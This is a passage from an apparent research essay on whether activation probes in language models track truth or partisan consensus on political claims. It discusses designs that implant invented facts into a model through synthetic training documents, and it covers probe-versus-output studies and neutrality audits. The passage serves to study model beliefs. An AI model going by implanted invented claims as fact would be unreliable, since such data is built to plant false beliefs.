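Implanted facts would allow a cleaner political test than any real dispute, because researchers could decide which side is right. For example, the claim could be that a new bridge shortened the average commute in an invented city. Some documents could report traffic measurements that support or contradict the claim. Others could be opinion pieces in which left-leaning writers assert it and right-leaning writers deny it, or the reverse.

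Forty such claims would allow ten for each combination of evidence and political side, and Slocum and colleagues have already implanted that many claims in one model. A second copy of the model could be trained on the same claims with the political sides swapped. If the probe's scores followed the measurements in both copies, the model would be using the evidence. If the scores changed when the sides were swapped, the model would be treating one side as more reliable, since nothing else about the claims would differ.

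Researchers could also vary how many documents each side writes, to measure the effect of a slanted corpus. For non-political claims, Slocum and colleagues studied the quantity, variety and apparent reliability of the documents, and found that variety greatly affected how widely the model applied a claim. Adding sources from invented parties would show how much of any effect comes from what the model had already learned about real parties.

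This experiment would have limits. Slocum and colleagues implanted separate factual claims, whereas a real partisan dispute usually involves a connected outlook and a set of values. Their documents also all supported the implanted claim. A model trained on conflicting documents might form a weaker belief, or just learn what each side says. Finally, fine-tuning on thousands of documents about an invented bridge concentrates training on the kind of fact that people normally mention in passing.

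### Do activations contain more than the answers?

A probe would be most valuable if it found facts that the model's answers don't reveal. Recent work suggests that this happens less often than it seems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

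It looks as if the model knew the answers and didn't give them. But Villuri and colleagues also looked at how strongly the model preferred "YES" to "NO". That preference is

$$m=u^\top h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the activation vector after the final layer and $u$ is the difference between the model's output weights for the two words. The model answers "YES" when $m$ is positive. So a yes-or-no answer is itself a linear probe, with a direction that comes from the model's own parameters.

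On the logic problems, $m$ had an AUROC of 0.89 without any extra training. The ranking was good, but the scores were 4.6 standard deviations too high. All of them were above zero, so the model answered "YES" to everything. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of problem that the researchers hadn't used to set it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's preference. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities.

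They distinguish three explanations for an uninformative answer:

- The answer is miscalibrated if the model's preference ranks statements well but the threshold is in the wrong place.
- The knowledge is concealed if a probe separates true from false but the model's preference doesn't.
- The knowledge is absent if neither does.

For example, when the models had to follow long paths on a grid, the probe had an AUROC of 0.58 and the preference had one of 0.54, so there was almost nothing to recover. On short paths, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.59, which suggests some concealed information.

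These checks would also be useful on disputed claims. If a model calls every political claim "misleading", its probabilities may still rank true claims above false ones. But a single new threshold can only fix a bias that affects both sides equally. If post-training had made the model more reluctant to accept the right's claims than the left's, a researcher would need a different threshold for each side, and labelled claims from both sides to find them.

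Other 2026 studies tested whether activations help predict a model's own mistakes, and found mostly small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt. It suggests the gain is small because a model's activations must encode its decision whether to refuse a question, but don't have to encode whether its answer is true.

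*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that asking a model for P(True), its probability that its own answer is correct, predicted failures better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 compared with 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question did better still, at 0.86 to 0.93. The probe could therefore have been detecting, in large part, how hard the question is for language models in general. A political equivalent would be a probe that gives a claim a middling score because it detects controversy, without detecting which side is right.

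*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It found that linear models fitted to a language model's activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. The linear models needed only a few dozen labelled examples, and the result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Many political disputes depend on such figures. But the study used written answers for comparison, and these can be a poor guide to a language model's full output probabilities. The linear models could also have combined related information, such as how wealthy a region is, into an estimate that the language model had never made.

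Misconceptions might be another exception. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on TruthfulQA, where the models' most probable answer was right only 29–40% of the time. A direction fitted on 50 TruthfulQA questions raised this to 72–81%. Widely repeated political falsehoods resemble these misconceptions, so the result would be encouraging if it reflected knowledge that the models' usual answers don't show. However, Namjoo and colleagues found that surface features often give away the correct answers in TruthfulQA, and 50 examples may be enough to learn some of those features. A direction fitted on school science questions, which avoids this problem, improved accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points on the three smaller models.

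None of these studies used politically disputed claims, but they suggest that anyone who reports a probe's score on such a claim should also report the model's own probability. The probe adds little if the two agree. If they disagree, the probe's score is credible only if the probe has been accurate on crossed statements with known answers.

### Is following the experts good enough?

A pragmatist might say that it doesn't matter whether a probe tracks truth or expert consensus, and for claims that specialists have studied well, this seems right. People who aren't climate scientists rely on the IPCC, and a probe that reliably tracked expert consensus would be right more often than most voters about both warming and vaccines. Accepting this view also lowers the standard of proof, since researchers would only have to show that the probe doesn't track a party's positions, not that it would detect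 an expert error.

But this argument also makes the probe less necessary. If the IPCC has already answered a question, a fact-checker can read its report, which gives reasons and can be quoted. The same is true of claims that professional fact-checkers have covered. DeVerna and colleagues found that summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped models far more than web search or extra reasoning. A probe's main advantage would be speed, since it could sort thousands of posts and pick out those a person should check first.

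A partisan tilt would matter even if the probe were used only to sort posts for fact-checkers. With the invented averages and spread used earlier, the probe would wrongly flag about 250 of every 1,000 true statements from the right and about 4 of every 1,000 from the left. Fact-checkers would check many more of the right's true claims, and a count of flagged posts would make the right look less honest than it is. They could partly guard against this by also checking a random sample of the posts that the probe passes.

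Identifying the speaker is also a risk, because it often reveals the party and gives a model a shortcut. DeVerna and colleagues identified the speaker of each claim in their prompts. Human fact-checkers need this information to understand the claim. Researchers can test for the shortcut by replacing the speaker's name with that of a politician from the other party and keeping the claim's wording the same. If the claim isn't about the speaker, its score shouldn't change.

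The argument for relying on consensus fails where experts are wrong or divided. A simulated expert body would confidently repeat the experts' mistake, and a test that used the same experts' labels would not reveal it. A translator might do better, but only if the model had learned enough evidence to reach a different conclusion. Activations usually add little to a model's own answers, so a probe that contradicts a strong consensus is much more likely to be wrong than right. Such a contradiction would justify looking at the evidence again but would not justify changing a fact-check.

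When experts are divided, as on the employment effects of some minimum-wage increases, the best verdict is that nobody knows yet. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models the option "Not enough information", which a two-way probe lacks. A score near 0.5 can have several other causes, so it isn't an adequate substitute. Fact-checkers would do better to publish the range of expert estimates.

Value disputes have no accepted answers to check a probe against. Even if a model had learned moral truths from human writing, nobody could tell whether a probe had found those truths or just the average opinion of the people who wrote the training text. A high score for "the rich should pay more tax" is therefore not a reason to believe the claim, and fact-checkers shouldn't use the score as evidence.

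### Auditing a model for neutrality

Scores on value statements could still be useful in an audit, where the aim is to learn about the model. If a probe consistently scored one side's values higher across many topics and wordings, and the auditor could rule out differences in tone and familiarity as the cause, the model would be representing those values more like accepted facts.

For factual claims, equal average scores for both sides would be the wrong target. Suppose that 80% of the left's claims in a sample are true, compared with 40% of the right's. With the invented group averages, the left's average score is

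$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$$

and the right's is

$$0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.30$$

Of the 0.50 gap between the two sides' average scores, 0.3 is political tilt and 0.2 comes from a difference in accuracy, which a probe should reflect. Forcing the averages to be equal would reward the side that made more false claims. The better measure is the gap between equally true statements from the two sides, which requires an answer key that both sides have some reason to trust.

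Many audits of neutrality measure behaviour instead. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model even-handed using only slanted training data, and presented this as an application of the ELK problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each prompt with the perspective of its response. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which the model had never seen in training. They then asked the model for matching responses from opposite sides of the same topic and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade whether it treated the two requests equally.

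The labelled model was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same responses without labels. Mismatched labels gave 49%, so the extra text in the prompt didn't cause the improvement. But the original model scored 82% before this training, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted data. The grader was also closely related to the model that wrote the training responses.

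With the "UNBIASED" label, the model is still simulating a judge, though a better one than any it has seen. Even-handedness also isn't the same as accuracy. A model could pass this audit by writing equally good essays for and against the claim that inflation fell under Reagan, but the essays wouldn't show whether it had learned the answer. An auditor who cares about both would have to test them separately, with paired requests for questions of value and a crossed set for questions of fact.
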